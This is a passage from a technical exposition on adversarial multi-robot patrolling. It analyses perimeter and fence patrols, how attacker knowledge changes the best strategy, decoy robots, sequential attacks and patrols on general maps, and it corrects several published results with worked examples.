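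Sensors may not work well during a turn either. In the 2011 model for imperfect sensors, a robot that turns in the attacker's segment gets another chance to detect the attacker, with the same probability of success. For the ring example with a one-step turn and a detection probability of 0.8, the model gives a guarantee of 0.219 at p ≈ 0.52. If the camera image is too blurred to use during the turn, the best guarantee is 0.2.

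Repeated looks also cause errors, because they are often not independent. The 2009 formula for sensors that detect less reliably at a distance is badly wrong for repeated looks. For each possible look, it multiplies the probability that the look takes place by the probability that it fails, then subtracts the product of all these numbers from 1. If any look can't take place, its term is zero, so the formula gives a detection probability of 1.

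Replacing each factor in the formula with 1 minus the probability that the look takes place and succeeds still gives too high a value. The formula treats a second visit as independent of the first, even though a second visit can happen only if the first did. For segment 2 of the ring example, with p = 1/3 and c = 0.8, the modified formula gives 0.734, but the correct value is 0.699. The 2011 chain avoids this error by following the robots step by step.

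But even the chain assumes that a miss doesn't change the sensor's chance of detecting the attacker on the next look. That is reasonable if misses come from random noise, but if the attacker is hiding behind a bush, a second look from the same place will probably fail too. With a detection chance of 0.5, three independent looks find 87.5% of attackers. If the chance is 0.5 because half of all attackers are invisible to the sensor, three looks still find only 50%. A designer who isn't sure whether misses are independent can ignore every visit after the first. This gives the earlier lower bound, c times the guarantee with perfect sensors, which holds however the later looks are related.

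The value of c can be too high if it is an average. A camera that finds 90% of test intruders by day and 50% at night may average 70%, but a full-knowledge attacker will come at night. The guarantee should use the lowest detection chance among the conditions the attacker can wait for.

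## Patrolling an open fence

A robot on an open fence has to turn back at each end. Agmon and colleagues give each of the k robots its own stretch of d = N/k segments, which it patrols back and forth. The robots no longer have to turn at the same moment, but only one robot can reach any given attacker, whereas on a perimeter the detection probabilities of two neighbouring robots add up.

### Why a fence is harder than a perimeter

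Agmon and colleagues compare a perimeter and a fence of the same length, each patrolled by four robots. Suppose both have 100 segments. When the robots circle the perimeter, one of them passes each segment every 25 steps. On the fence, each robot goes back and forth over its own 25 segments, and a round trip takes 48 steps even if turning takes no time. The robot passes the middle of its stretch every 24 steps but visits each end only every 48. In general, if there are d segments per robot, the longest gap between visits is d steps on the perimeter and 2d − 2 on the fence.

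Attackers therefore have much more time. On a perimeter, random turns are useful if the penetration time t is between d/2 and d − 2. On a fence, for robots that lose no time in turning, Oshrat and colleagues give the range

d − 1 ≤ t ≤ 2d − 3.

Below this range, a robot at one end cannot reach the other end in time, while above it, a robot that goes back and forth catches every attacker. The upper limit allows for an attacker who enters an end segment just as the robot leaves it. In the perimeter model such an attack fails at once, which would lower the limit by one step. With 25 segments per robot and an attack of 24 steps, robots on a fixed circuit of the perimeter catch every attacker, but a robot on the fence has just enough time to get from one end of its stretch to the other.

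The calculation is also longer. Robots on a perimeter always have the same surroundings, so one detection function for each empty segment is enough. On a fence, a robot near an end may soon have to turn back, so the detection probability depends on the robot's position as well as the attacker's. With d robot positions and d segments, there are d² functions instead of d. Including the heading of directional robots would double this number, but symmetry makes the extra functions unnecessary, since a robot heading right in the second segment is the mirror image of one heading left in the second-to-last segment.

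To compute the functions, the designer can build one Markov chain for each segment the attacker might choose. That segment is the absorbing state, and a robot at either end of the stretch turns with probability 1. In 2008, Agmon and colleagues gave a running time of O(d²t) for computing all the functions. Since t is less than 2d, this is at most O(d³), if an operation on a whole polynomial counts as one step.

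### The MaximinFence procedure

The 2011 paper then chooses the movement probabilities with a procedure called MaximinFence:

1. Compute all d² detection functions.
2. For each robot position, take the d functions for that position and use FindP to find the p with the largest minimum.
3. Return the list of d values.

On patrol, the robot looks up the value for its current segment. A directional robot reads the list in reverse order when it is heading the other way. The procedure takes polynomial time because it runs FindP only d times.

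For omnidirectional robots, Buermann and Zhang also find a separate best p for each position. On a fence of 25 segments, these values are close to 1/2, especially near the middle, and exactly 1/2 in the middle segment.

However, the functions in step 1 assume that the robot uses the same p wherever it goes, so FindP returns the best p for a robot that starts in a given segment and never changes p. The robot on patrol changes p when it enters another segment, so it follows a strategy that the procedure has never evaluated.

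### A test on four segments

A small case shows how much this matters. Suppose an omnidirectional robot patrols segments 1 to 4, numbered from left to right, and the penetration time is three steps. In segments 2 and 3 it steps left with probability p and right with probability q = 1 − p. At the ends it has to turn back. If p is the same in both inner segments, the detection probabilities are:

| Robot in | Attack in 1 | Attack in 2 | Attack in 3 | Attack in 4 |
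|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | – | 1 | q | q² |
| Segment 2 | p + qp² | – | q + pq | q² |
| Segment 3 | p² | p + pq | – | q + pq² |
| Segment 4 | p² | p | 1 | – |

For example, a robot in segment 2 reaches segment 3 either by stepping right immediately, with probability q, or by stepping left, turning back at the end and then stepping right, with probability pq.

MaximinFence treats each row separately. In the row for segment 2, the lowest curves are p + qp² and q², which cross where p³ − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.347, which gives a detection probability of 0.426. The row for segment 3 is the mirror image, so the procedure computes p ≈ 0.653 and the same detection probability.

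On patrol, the robot uses both values. From segment 2 it steps right with probability 0.653, but from segment 3 it does so with probability only 0.347. If the attacker enters segment 4 while the robot is in segment 1 or 2, the robot has to make both of these moves. The detection probability is

0.653 × 0.347 ≈ 0.227.

This is little more than half of the claimed 0.426 and lower than the 0.25 that the robot can guarantee by using p = 1/2 in both inner segments. The procedure sends the robot towards the middle from either side, which leaves the far end poorly protected.

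The row for segment 1 shows the error more clearly. Its minimum is largest at p = 0, where the robot crosses the whole fence and catches every intruder. (FindP would miss this value because it only searches strictly between 0 and 1.) But the robot has to step right from segment 1 whatever p is, and it never uses p = 0 in segments 2 and 3, where that value would make a difference.

The claimed guarantee of 0.426 would hold if the robot knew when an attack began and kept the same p until it ended. A designer who wants a guarantee from a single p can instead put all d² functions into one search. This search compares about d⁴/2 pairs, so it is slower but still takes polynomial time. Checking a fine grid of values of p also works. On the four-segment fence, p² and q² are the lowest functions, and the smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2.

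### What separate probabilities can achieve without a heading

On the four-segment fence, no choice of probabilities for the procedure can guarantee detection with probability greater than 1/4. Suppose the robot steps left with probability a in segment 2 and b in segment 3. It crosses from segment 1 to segment 4 in time with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and from segment 4 to segment 1 with probability ab. The product of these two probabilities is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so they cannot both be greater than 1/4. Allowing the robot to stand still doesn't help, because it must move at every step to cross in time.

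This is a special case of a result by Duan, Paccagnan and Bullo (2020), in *Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance as Stackelberg Games*, for a robot whose next move depends only on its position. They prove that for a fence of d segments and a penetration time of d − 1 or d steps, the only optimal choice is p = 1/2 in every inner segment. The guarantee is then (1/2)^(d − 2), which is 1/4 for four segments, 1/32 for seven, and about one in eight million for 25.

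For most longer attacks, the proof that p = 1/2 is best depends on an unproved conjecture that there is only one optimal patrol. Exchanging the probabilities of left and right in every segment leaves a patrol's guarantee unchanged, so exchanging them in an optimal patrol gives another optimal patrol. If there is only one, the two must be the same, and every probability must be 1/2.

As evidence, they tried 27,000 random patrols on fences of five and six segments with an attack lasting eight steps, and none did as well as p = 1/2. Only the six-segment test matters, because a robot going back and forth on a five-segment fence catches every attacker within eight steps.

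### Choosing all the probabilities together

To go back and forth, a robot must use its heading as well as its position. In their work on fences, Oshrat and colleagues let the probabilities depend on both. Their robots are directional and can reverse without losing time. A robot heading right in segment i goes straight on with probability pᵢ. A robot heading left uses the value for the mirror-image segment, d + 1 − i. The two end values are fixed because the robot can't leave its stretch, so the designer has d − 2 values to choose.

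There are again d² detection functions, but each now contains every value the robot may use on its way to the attacker. The designer looks for the set of values that maximizes the smallest of these functions. This avoids the error in MaximinFence, because changing the value in one segment changes the detection probability of every route that passes through it.

A fence of five segments with a penetration time of four steps shows where the gain comes from. First, suppose the robot goes straight with the same probability p in segments 2, 3 and 4. It is least likely to catch the attacker when it is in segment 4, heading right, and the attacker enters segment 1. To get there in time, the robot has to turn at once and then go straight twice, which has probability (1 − p)p². This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/27, or about 0.148.

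With separate values, the same probability is (1 − p₄)p₃p₄. The robot gains nothing by turning in the middle segment, so it always goes straight on there (p₃ = 1). In segments 2 and 4, it goes straight on or turns back with equal probability (p₂ = p₄ = 1/2). The probability rises to 1/4, and no other combination of robot position, heading and attacked segment gives a lower one. No choice of these values can guarantee more than 1/4, because p₄(1 − p₄) never exceeds 1/4.

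The best guarantees for this fence are therefore:

| What the robot's next move depends on | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Position only | 0.125 |
| Heading, with one p for all inner segments | 0.148 |
| Position and heading | 0.25 |

Oshrat and colleagues state a theorem that separate values always beat a single p when t = d − 1, the shortest useful penetration time. The printed version needs correction because it has the designer lower p_{d−2} (p₃ on five segments), which would make the worst case worse. The accompanying explanation refers to p_{d−1} instead, and lowering that value does help on five segments. Changing p₄ from 2/3 to 1/2, with the other values unchanged, raises the guarantee from 0.148 to 0.167.

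The theorem also fails for four segments. A robot in segment 3 heading right reaches an attacker in segment 1 with probability (1 − p₃)p₃, which is at most 1/4. Using p = 1/2 in every segment already guarantees a detection probability of 1/4, so letting p vary by segment does not improve the guarantee.

### Gains on longer fences

Oshrat and colleagues compared the guarantees from separate values of p with those from the best single p, for fences of various lengths and penetration times. They report that separate values gave higher guarantees in every case, with the largest advantage when attacks were short. For seven segments and eight steps, the guarantee rises from 0.303 to 0.5. For five segments and six steps, it rises only from 0.48 to 0.52.

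The time an attacker needs can matter more than the choice of policy. On the seven-segment fence, even a policy with separate values guarantees a detection probability of only 0.25 if the attack takes seven steps. Strengthening the fence enough to delay the attacker by one more step doubles this to 0.5.

They also tested fences with one weak segment, which an attacker can penetrate in less time than the others. On a fence with six segments, where the other five had a penetration time of eight steps, separate values helped most when the weak segment was near an end. The robot can then spend more time near that end and less in the middle, which is easier to protect.

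Neighbouring robots can also share a segment. Suppose two robots patrol nine segments and an attack takes six steps. If they divide the fence into stretches of four and five segments, the longer stretch limits the guarantee to 0.52, even with separate values. If each robot takes five segments and both visit the middle one, the guarantee rises to 0.62, because sharing the middle segment lets each robot spend more time at its outer end.

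Sharing segments doesn't always help. Ten segments divide evenly into two stretches of five, but sharing the middle two makes both stretches six segments long. Separate stretches gave the better guarantee for a penetration time of five steps, but at seven steps the help from the other robot outweighed the extra length.

### Perimeters with weak segments

A perimeter with equal segments has no ends to favour, but weak segments create a similar difficulty. Oshrat, Agmon and Kraus (2020) studied this in *Non-Uniform Policies for Multi-Robot Asymmetric Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Domains*, using robots that turn together. They prove that the best single p has the same guarantee as if every segment were as weak as the weakest one, because the attacker can pick the weak segment and wait until the robots are in the worst position to protect it. With eight segments per robot and a penetration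 time of six steps, a single segment that takes only four steps to penetrate lowers the guarantee from 0.477 to 0.148.

Since the robots move in formation, they are all at the same place in their stretches. The designer can combine the stretches into one by taking the shortest penetration time at each place across all stretches. In one example with four robots and 20 segments, the five combined times were 4, 2, 3, 4 and 3 steps. The weak segments need not be symmetric, so each of the five segments has a separate value of p for each direction. The best single p guaranteed a detection probability of 0.25, and using the ten separate values raised this to 0.349.

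Each of these values belongs to a particular place on the perimeter, so the guarantee may fall if the designer assigns them to the segments in a different order. It may also fall if a robot loses track of its position and applies the wrong value. On a perimeter with a single p, the robot only needs to keep the formation.

### Polynomial time and optimality

FindP works only for a single p, so Oshrat and colleagues used standard numerical methods that start from trial values and improve them step by step. One of these, the Nelder–Mead method, keeps a small group of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst one.

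These methods gave good results within 24 hours on short fences. For eight segments and a penetration time of ten steps, they had returned no result after nine days. On perimeters, Oshrat and colleagues got no result after four days for 12 segments per robot, which requires choosing 24 values.

For larger cases, the fence paper proposes a program called ATAPS, which chooses a search method to fit the time available. It can use the numerical methods, try every combination on a grid, or start from random values and keep making small improvements. For eight segments and ten steps, the random search was faster than the grid search and found a better patrol. On larger problems, the grid quickly becomes too big to search. With nine segments per robot on a perimeter with weak segments, trying 100 levels for each of the 18 values would mean 10³⁶ combinations.

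With separate values, the fence calculation no longer has a polynomial time bound or a proof of optimality. A numerical search may stop at a set of values that no small change improves, even though a very different set would be better. Oshrat and colleagues call the results "(semi-)optimal". The advantage over a single p still holds wherever they computed both guarantees exactly, because a patrol can be better than the best single p without being optimal.

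Checking the guarantee of a given patrol is still easy. Once the designer fixes the values, the Markov chain contains ordinary numbers instead of polynomials in many variables. For each attacked segment, the same backward calculation as on a perimeter gives the detection probability from every position and heading. With eight segments and ten steps, this takes 8 × 16 × 10 = 1,280 updates, which a computer does in a fraction of a second.

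A designer who finds a patrol by simulation should always do this check. The perimeter paper uses 200,000 simulated rounds to estimate each guarantee, and a search that compares thousands of such estimates tends to pick a patrol whose estimate is too high by chance. The exact calculation removes this error, but it doesn't show whether a better patrol exists. To determine that, the designer needs an upper bound, like the one that p₄(1 − p₄) gives for the fence of five segments.

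## Choosing the right assumptions about the attacker

The patrols described so far are designed to stop an attacker with full knowledge, as is the 2011 algorithm by Agmon and colleagues. Real attackers often know less, and a patrol that exploits this can catch many more of them. But the same patrol may catch none if attackers know more than the designer assumed.

### What the attacker can see

*Patrol Security Game* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of attacker, all of whom know the patroller's strategy in advance. With full visibility, the attacker learns the patroller's position each time the patroller reaches a site. With local visibility, the attacker picks a site, waits there and strikes when the patroller leaves. With no visibility, the attacker never finds out where the patroller is.

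In other models, the attacker may not even know the patroller's strategy, or may also see the patroller's next move, as in *Regstar* (2021) and the model by Kůr and colleagues.

For omnidirectional robots in the ring example, these assumptions make a large difference:

| Attacker | Best patrol | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any segment at random | Fixed circuit | 4/5 |
| Knows the strategy but can't see the robots | Fixed circuit from a secret random starting point | 4/5 |
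| Sees the robots but must strike before they move | Random choice of three routes | 2/3 |
| Sees the robots at all times | Best single p (1/3 or 2/3) | 11/27 |
| Also sees their next move | Best single p (1/2) | 1/4 |

The last row can be calculated directly. Suppose the attacker strikes as the robots set off clockwise, and the attack lasts three steps including this one. The robots reach segment 4 in time only if the next two moves are also clockwise, and segment 5 only if both are anticlockwise. These happen with probabilities (1 − p)² and p², and the smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2. If the robots set off anticlockwise, the same two probabilities apply to segments 2 and 3.

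### An attacker who knows nothing

If the attacker knows nothing about the patrol and picks a segment at random, the robots need a high average detection probability. In 2008, Agmon and colleagues proved that the best patrol in this case is a fixed circuit in which the robots never turn around.

The published proof uses induction on the number of turns, but a shorter argument also works. The average detection probability is the expected number of different segments the robots scan during an attack, divided by the number of segments the attacker might choose. A robot can scan at most one new segment per step, and a robot on a fixed circuit scans one at every step. A turn either takes time or sends the robot back over segments it has just scanned.

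In the ring example, the circuit covers three of the four empty segments, so its detection probability averages 3/4 over the four. The maximin patrol with p = 1/3 averages only 0.53. Agmon and colleagues give a larger case, with 12 empty segments between robots and an attack that takes 11 steps. There the circuit averages 0.917 and the maximin patrol 0.575, but at the weakest segment the circuit's detection probability is 0 and the maximin patrol's is 0.429.

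An attacker who knows nothing about the patrol does not necessarily choose at random, however. In an experiment described below, people who saw only a still picture of the robots mostly chose segments near the middle of the gap. With 12 empty segments, 28% picked the last one, which is the only segment the circuit misses. About 8% would have picked it if they had chosen at random.

### Partial knowledge and the Combine algorithm

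An attacker who watches for a few seconds may notice that the robots never turn. For this situation, Agmon and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Combine, which looks for a p that gives a high average without leaving some segments much weaker than others. It maximises

w × (average detection probability) − (1 − w) × (standard deviation),

where the standard deviation measures how unequal the segments are, and the designer chooses the weight w between 0 and 1.

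For directional robots with a one-step turn, the ring example gives these results, with w = 1/2 for Combine:

| Patrol | p | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuit | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Combine | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Maximin | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

To test the three patrols, the researchers had 68 computer science students play the attacker against four simulated robots. In the first of three stages, the players saw only a still picture. In the second, they watched five seconds of the patrol before each choice. In the last, they had three minutes to attack as often as they liked and could see whether each attempt succeeded. The settings had 8 to 16 segments between robots and attacks that took 5 to 15 steps.

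The fixed circuit caught the most attackers when they saw a still picture. When attackers watched for five seconds, all three patrols had similar averages. Combine's worst result was better than the circuit's, and its best result was better than the maximin patrol's. In the three-minute games, the maximin patrol did significantly better than Combine.

The last stage did not formally include the fixed circuit, partly because the researchers expected players to work out the pattern and get bored. But in two of the six settings Combine chose p = 1, which produces the same patrol. That patrol caught 30% or more of the attackers over the full three minutes, but only 20% once the researchers left out the first 30 seconds. So half a minute of watching was enough to make the circuit much less effective.

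These tests give only modest support for Combine, which was meant for the middle stage. Its advantage there appeared when comparing the highest and lowest quarters of the results, but the averages were about the same. It also has no useful guarantee when it chooses p = 1. The maximin patrol's detection rate stayed above its guarantee in every stage, as the theory predicts.

*Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol*, a follow-up by Agmon, Kraus and colleagues, again considered attackers with partial knowledge. It bounded the attacker's uncertainty about where to strike, derived patrols from these bounds and tested them against human players.

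### A patroller the attacker cannot see

An attacker may know how guards choose their routes without being able to see where the guards are, for instance because they patrol inside a building or wear plain clothes. In *Optimizing Randomized Patrols*, Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2009) model this as a game on a network of n places. The patroller chooses a walk through the network, staying put or moving to a neighbouring place in each period. The attacker chooses a place and m consecutive periods in which to attack it. The patroller wins if they are at that place during at least one of those periods.

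The ring example is easy to solve under this assumption. A robot catches an attacker if it is already in the attacked segment when the attack begins or enters it on one of the next three moves, so m is 4. Suppose one robot circles a ring of five segments, starting from a random one. During any attack it visits four of the five segments, and the attacker doesn't know which four, so the detection probability is 4/5.

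No patrol can guarantee more, because the value is at most m/n, as it was for the guard in the building with n rooms. The same limit applies to a larger ring with one robot for every five segments, because k robots can cover at most 4k of the 5k segments.

A circuit from a random starting point works equally well on any map with a round trip that visits every place exactly once, so the value of the game on such a map is m/n if m is less than n. As with the secret coin, though, the guarantee no longer holds once the attacker sees a robot pass.

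For other maps, Alpern and colleagues find bounds by looking for places that a patrol cannot protect at the same time. If seven rooms are in a row and an attack lasts two periods, no patrol can visit two of rooms 1, 3, 5 and 7 within two periods, so an attacker who picks one of these four at random is caught at most a quarter of the time. The patroller can guarantee a quarter by choosing at random between four pairs of rooms (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, or 6 and 7) and moving back and forth within the chosen pair. This catches every attack on that pair, so the value is exactly 1/4.

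A building where all the wings open off one lobby is harder to guard than a ring. With five wings and an attack lasting four periods, the patroller can enter at most two wings during an attack, since every trip between wings goes through the lobby. An attacker who picks a wing at random is therefore caught with probability at most 2/5, and the patroller can guarantee this probability. If the lobby and wings formed a ring of six places instead, the patroller could guarantee 4/6. In another small network, adding one passage or making one place impossible to attack raised the guaranteed probability from 1/3 to 1/2, but adding some other passages or protecting some other places made no difference.

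For a line of n places and an attack lasting m periods, where m is at least n − 1, the paper gives a value of m/(2(n − 1)), capped at 1. The patroller goes back and forth from a random starting point, and the attacker picks one of the two ends at a random time. On the four-segment fence with a three-step attack, the value is 4/6, or 2/3. If the attacker can see the robot, and the robot's next move depends only on its position, the best guarantee is 1/4.

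The printed theorem for lines gives this value for a game of any length, but the result holds only if the game is long enough. In a game of four periods, there is only one possible attack interval, and the robot can catch any attacker by walking the four-segment fence from end to end during that interval.

In short games, the attacker also needs to choose the time carefully. In a five-period game with six places in a row and a three-period attack, an attacker who is equally likely to strike at any time can limit the detection probability to 13/30. By choosing the time and place together, the attacker can lower it to 3/8.

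### Watching only one place

Many intruders can see the place they plan to enter but not the rest of the patrol. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2019), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, let the attacker arrive early and watch for the uniformed patroller. In some cases, the patroller then stops only a quarter as many attacks. Their main result is that the attacker should start in the second period of the patroller's absence, and that the patroller should never go to the same location in two consecutive periods.

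Alpern and colleagues find that an attacker should often strike immediately when the patroller follows a known regular tour. Against a random patroller, the attacker does better to wait, and to restart the wait if the patroller comes back. On several networks, the attacker's best strategy doesn't require knowing how the patroller moves.

So a designer who tests a patrol only against attackers who strike as soon as a robot leaves may overestimate how well it works, as tests by Ward and colleagues also showed.

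### Lin's perimeter game

An attacker who watches one place on a perimeter before attacking may gain nothing by it. Lin (2020), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, considers patrollers who leave a base, go once around the perimeter without turning back, and return. The defender chooses when to send them out, but can send at most a long-run average of λ patrollers per unit of time. An attack takes time t, and each patroller who passes during it detects the attacker independently with probability c. The attacker can watch the chosen place for as long as necessary before starting.

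An average of λt patrollers pass any point during an attack. Since a second detection adds nothing, the defender does better if about the same number pass during every attack than if many pass during some attacks and none during others. If λt is a whole number, the defender can send out patrollers at fixed intervals of 1/λ, so that exactly λt of them pass during every attack.

Fixed intervals have a weakness if λt is not a whole number. If λt is 3.2, for example, an attack that starts at a random moment meets three or four patrollers, but an attack that starts just after a patroller has passed always meets only three.

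Lin removes this advantage by making some departures random. The defender divides time into blocks of length t, and each block into four equal parts. A patroller always leaves at three of the four resulting time points. At the fourth, one leaves with probability 0.2, independently of the other blocks. After allowing for the patroller's travel time to the attacker's location, an attack covers three certain departures and one uncertain one, whenever it begins. The attacker learns nothing about the uncertain departure by watching earlier patrollers.

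In general, let n be the whole-number part of λt and r the remainder. Each block then has n certain departures and one with probability r. The value of the game is

V = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)ⁿ − r(1 − c)ⁿ⁺¹.

For λt = 3.2 and c = 1/2, V is 0.8875. Fixed intervals guarantee 0.875 against an attacker who watches. The attacker can't predict patrols sent out at completely random times (a Poisson process), but these give only 0.80 because some attacks meet no patrollers.

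The defender can't do better by hiding the patrollers. Even an attacker who sees nothing can choose a time when the expected number of patrollers is no more than about λt. For that average, detection is most likely when the number is always one of the two nearest whole numbers, which gives V. Lin's schedule already reaches V with visible patrollers. Hiding them only simplifies the schedule, because fixed intervals from a secret random starting time are then enough.

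In the opening example of the 100-metre fence, robots pass every 25 seconds on average and an attack takes 20 seconds, so λt is 0.8. Lin's schedule sends out a robot with probability 0.8 every 20 seconds. With perfect sensors, it catches 80% of attackers, even if they watch the fence at their chosen spot, while the clockwork patrol catches none of those who watch.

But four robots can't replace the random turns. A trip round the fence takes 100 seconds and includes five possible departures, which all go ahead with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The defender therefore needs a fifth robot about a third of the time, and five robots on a regular schedule would catch every attacker anyway. Lin limits the average number of trips, which suits a defender who wants to save wages or battery power, but not one who owns only four robots.

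The result also depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker who can see 20 metres along the fence, or has an accomplice at the base, can wait for a cancelled departure and then enter safely.

The defender also has to commit first, because the game would have no solution if both sides chose at the same time. The limit on patrollers applies only in the long run, so whatever times the attacker is likely to choose, the defender could schedule many patrollers early and none later.

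### Limited time to watch

When a defender has a fixed number of patrollers for the day, an attacker who counts several going by knows that fewer remain. Lin gives the example of 40 patrollers in a 12-hour day, with an attack that takes ten minutes and an attacker who can hide for about an hour.

A patroller passes in 40 of the 72 ten-minute blocks, or 56%. The attacker can watch at most five full blocks before an attack. If a patroller passed in all five, 35 of the other 67 blocks have one, so the chance of meeting a patroller is still 52%. If the defender picks the 40 blocks at random and the sensors are perfect, watching for an hour therefore lowers the detection probability by less than four percentage points.

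In other models the attacker decides what to watch. Talmor and Agmon (2017), in *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, describe earlier work on attackers who observe only some targets, because watching all of them would be too expensive or dangerous. These attackers observe for a fixed time and update their beliefs from what they see. A defender who knows how long they watch can catch more of them.

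### Making the patrol look stronger

Talmor and Agmon study two ways a defender can appear to have more robots than it does. In one, they assume that the attacker can see only a stretch of the perimeter, called the window, and will attack there. The robots keep closer together inside the window than outside, so the attacker overestimates how many there are.

Robots on a fixed circuit at constant speed can't keep passing for a larger team, because they leave the window the attacker can see more often than other robots can arrive to replace them. They can if they drive faster while out of sight. On a perimeter of 100 segments with a window of 20, four robots that double their speed outside the window can pass for six.

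Robots that turn at random don't need the extra speed. The robots in the window often turn back before leaving it, and spare robots wait on both sides to take their places when needed. If the robots drift too far in one direction, the program adjusts their next moves to bring them back, while keeping the proportion of turns about the same. This can make a team appear larger than it is, but always less than twice as large.

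The weak point is the rest of the perimeter, where fewer robots remain. Talmor and Agmon left the detection probabilities there to future work. The method also gives no guarantee against a full-knowledge attacker, who would not be fooled about the team's size.

The other method adds scarecrows, which look and move like robots but have no sensors. Suppose a team patrols 80 segments, turning around takes one step, and an attack takes eight steps. Five real robots guarantee a detection probability of only 0.049, while eight would guarantee 0.421. If the team has five real robots and three scarecrows, and the attacker can't tell them apart, each one is real with probability 5/8, so the detection probability at the weakest point is 5/8 × 0.421, or about 0.26.

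The attacker may even know that three of the eight are scarecrows. Talmor and Agmon point out that this would not change the best place to attack, because all the detection probabilities fall by the same factor. The defender only has to assign the scarecrows' positions at random and keep them secret.

On the 100-metre fence, four real robots and one scarecrow can match the 80% detection guarantee of Lin's schedule. They follow a fixed circuit 20 metres apart, so one of them passes every point every 20 seconds. Every attack meets exactly one of the five, which is real with probability 4/5. But if the attacker finds out which one is the scarecrow, for example because the scarecrow drives past an accomplice without reacting, the guarantee falls to zero.

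### Attacks in sequence

So far we have assumed that a robot reports each intruder and keeps patrolling. If it must instead stay to deal with the intruder, it leaves a gap that an accomplice can use. Agmon and colleagues introduced this problem in 2014 and extended the work in 2019. A false alarm can also draw a patroller away.

In this model, a second attacker strikes only if the robots catch the first. The attackers win if either gets through. They choose the place and time of both attacks before the first one, knowing the patrol strategy and where the robots are at that moment.

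When one of the k robots stops, the others have to spread out evenly again. If seven robots start 12 segments apart, the remaining six end up 14 segments apart. The two neighbours of the stopped robot each move five segments towards the gap, and the others move less. If all the robots drive straight to their new positions, the attackers can work out which segments no robot will visit in time. The robots therefore take random routes to those positions.

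For a short time, no route can cover all the segments near the missing robot. If an attack takes eight steps, about eight segments are out of reach at first, and the robot dealing with the intruder has to keep watching them. After four steps, its neighbours are close enough to take over. The 2014 version also allows security cameras to watch these segments.

If the robots know exactly when the second attack will come, they can guarantee a detection probability of 1/2. They move into suitable positions, and each then drives forwards or backwards with equal probability. If they know only a range of possible times, they can guarantee 1/2, 1/3 or at least 1/4, depending on the range. For the widest ranges, each robot picks a short back-and-forth route at random from a set, and visits every segment on that route in any t consecutive steps. The designer can compute all these patrols in polynomial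 time.

The 2019 paper's further claim that no strategy can guarantee a detection probability above 1/2 is wrong for late attacks. Suppose the remaining robots have had time to spread out ten segments apart, and an attack takes eight steps. If the robots then follow a fixed circuit from a secret random starting point, they will visit nine of every ten segments during the attack. The attackers chose the place in advance, so the detection probability is 9/10.

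If the second attack can come at any time, the robots must also keep the length of the reorganisation secret. For seven robots on 84 segments and an attack lasting eight steps, Agmon and colleagues found a reorganisation plan that guarantees a detection probability of 0.5 if the second attack comes immediately after the first is detected. The steady patrol guarantees only 0.15 with seven robots and 0.05 with six. But the reorganisation plan leaves a segment unprotected if the second attack comes 12 steps later. The researchers prove that any fixed reorganisation time leaves such a gap, because the attackers know when and where the robots will finish.

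The robots therefore draw a reorganisation time at random, and then each draws a route of that length. In ten settings with three to eight robots and up to 84 segments, the best plans guaranteed 88 to 98% of the steady patrol's detection probability. The shortest reorganisation time was usually the most likely to be drawn, since it brings the robots back to the steady patrol soonest.

Finding these plans takes a lot of computation. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, and because the robots choose routes independently, the chance that at least one robot arrives in time involves products of the unknown probabilities. To shorten the list, the program drops any route that another can replace without lowering the detection probability for any place or time of attack. In one case with 12-step routes, this left 3,355 of 21,745. In tests on more than 11,000 settings, the reduction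 usually removed most of the routes, but the number that remain can still grow exponentially.

Even then, the solver gives only an approximate solution, so a better plan may exist. Letting each move depend on just the last few steps didn't make the problem easier. With five robots, 30 segments and at most ten steps, one of these shorter-memory models had more than 50 million variables. Four standard solvers failed to produce results with such models.

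Assuming that the attackers choose everything in advance helps the robots. Each robot sticks to the route it has drawn, so an accomplice who could watch the robots regroup might recognise a route and pick a segment that it misses.

### Simultaneous attacks

The 2019 model excludes simultaneous attacks. Agmon and colleagues show that two attackers can sometimes make sure that one of them gets through, but assume that the attackers will not accept a plan in which the other is always caught.

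The ring example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the robots need one step to turn, and two attackers enter segments 2 and 5 at the same time. To reach segment 5 in three steps, the robots must turn immediately and then drive forwards, which leaves no time to reach segment 2. At least one attacker therefore gets through, whatever p is.

Omnidirectional robots can reach both segments, but for some pairs of segments they rarely do. With p = 1/3, they catch a single attacker with probability at least 11/27. If two attackers enter segments 3 and 5 together, the robots catch both with probability only 1/27, even if they don't have to stop after the first detection, because they must step anticlockwise three times in a row. A designer who expects several attackers and needs to keep them all out can't rely on the guarantee for a single attacker.

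## Patrolling a general map: hardness results and exact programs

A robot patrolling a building often has more than two ways to go, and some rooms are easier to break into or contain more valuable things than others. Basilico and colleagues model such a site as a directed graph, a set of places with arrows showing where the patroller can go in one step. Some places are targets, each with its own penetration time and its own value to the patroller and to the attacker. The others only connect the targets.

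Suppose a lobby connects three rooms, A, B and C. The patroller alternates between the lobby and a room, choosing A with probability a and B and C with probability b each, so a + 2b = 1. An attack takes three steps in A and five in B or C. The attacker's best time to strike is while the patroller is in a room. From there the patroller can enter one room within three steps and two within five, so the detection probability is a in room A and 1 − (1 − b)² in B or C. These probabilities are equal at b ≈ 0.27, which guarantees a detection probability of 0.46. Choosing all three rooms equally often guarantees only 1/3.

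How often the patroller should choose A also depends on the value of the contents. If the contents of B and C are worth three times as much as those of A, a patroller that wants to minimize the largest expected loss should choose A only about 10% of the time.

A perimeter patrol needs only one parameter, and the attacker faces the same situation at every step. On a general map, each passage has its own probability, and the attacker's best moment depends on where the patroller is. The main example in Basilico and colleagues' framework has 29 places and five targets, which gives 145 combinations of target and patroller position.

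### Can a fixed cycle visit every target in time?

Before randomising, the designer should check whether a fixed route can return to every target within its penetration time, since such a route catches every attacker.

For this check, we can reduce the map to the targets and the shortest travel times between them, since a detour never helps a patroller on a fixed route. Some maps, such as the 29-place example, fail the check immediately. The round trip between two of its targets takes longer than either target's penetration time, so no fixed route can protect both.

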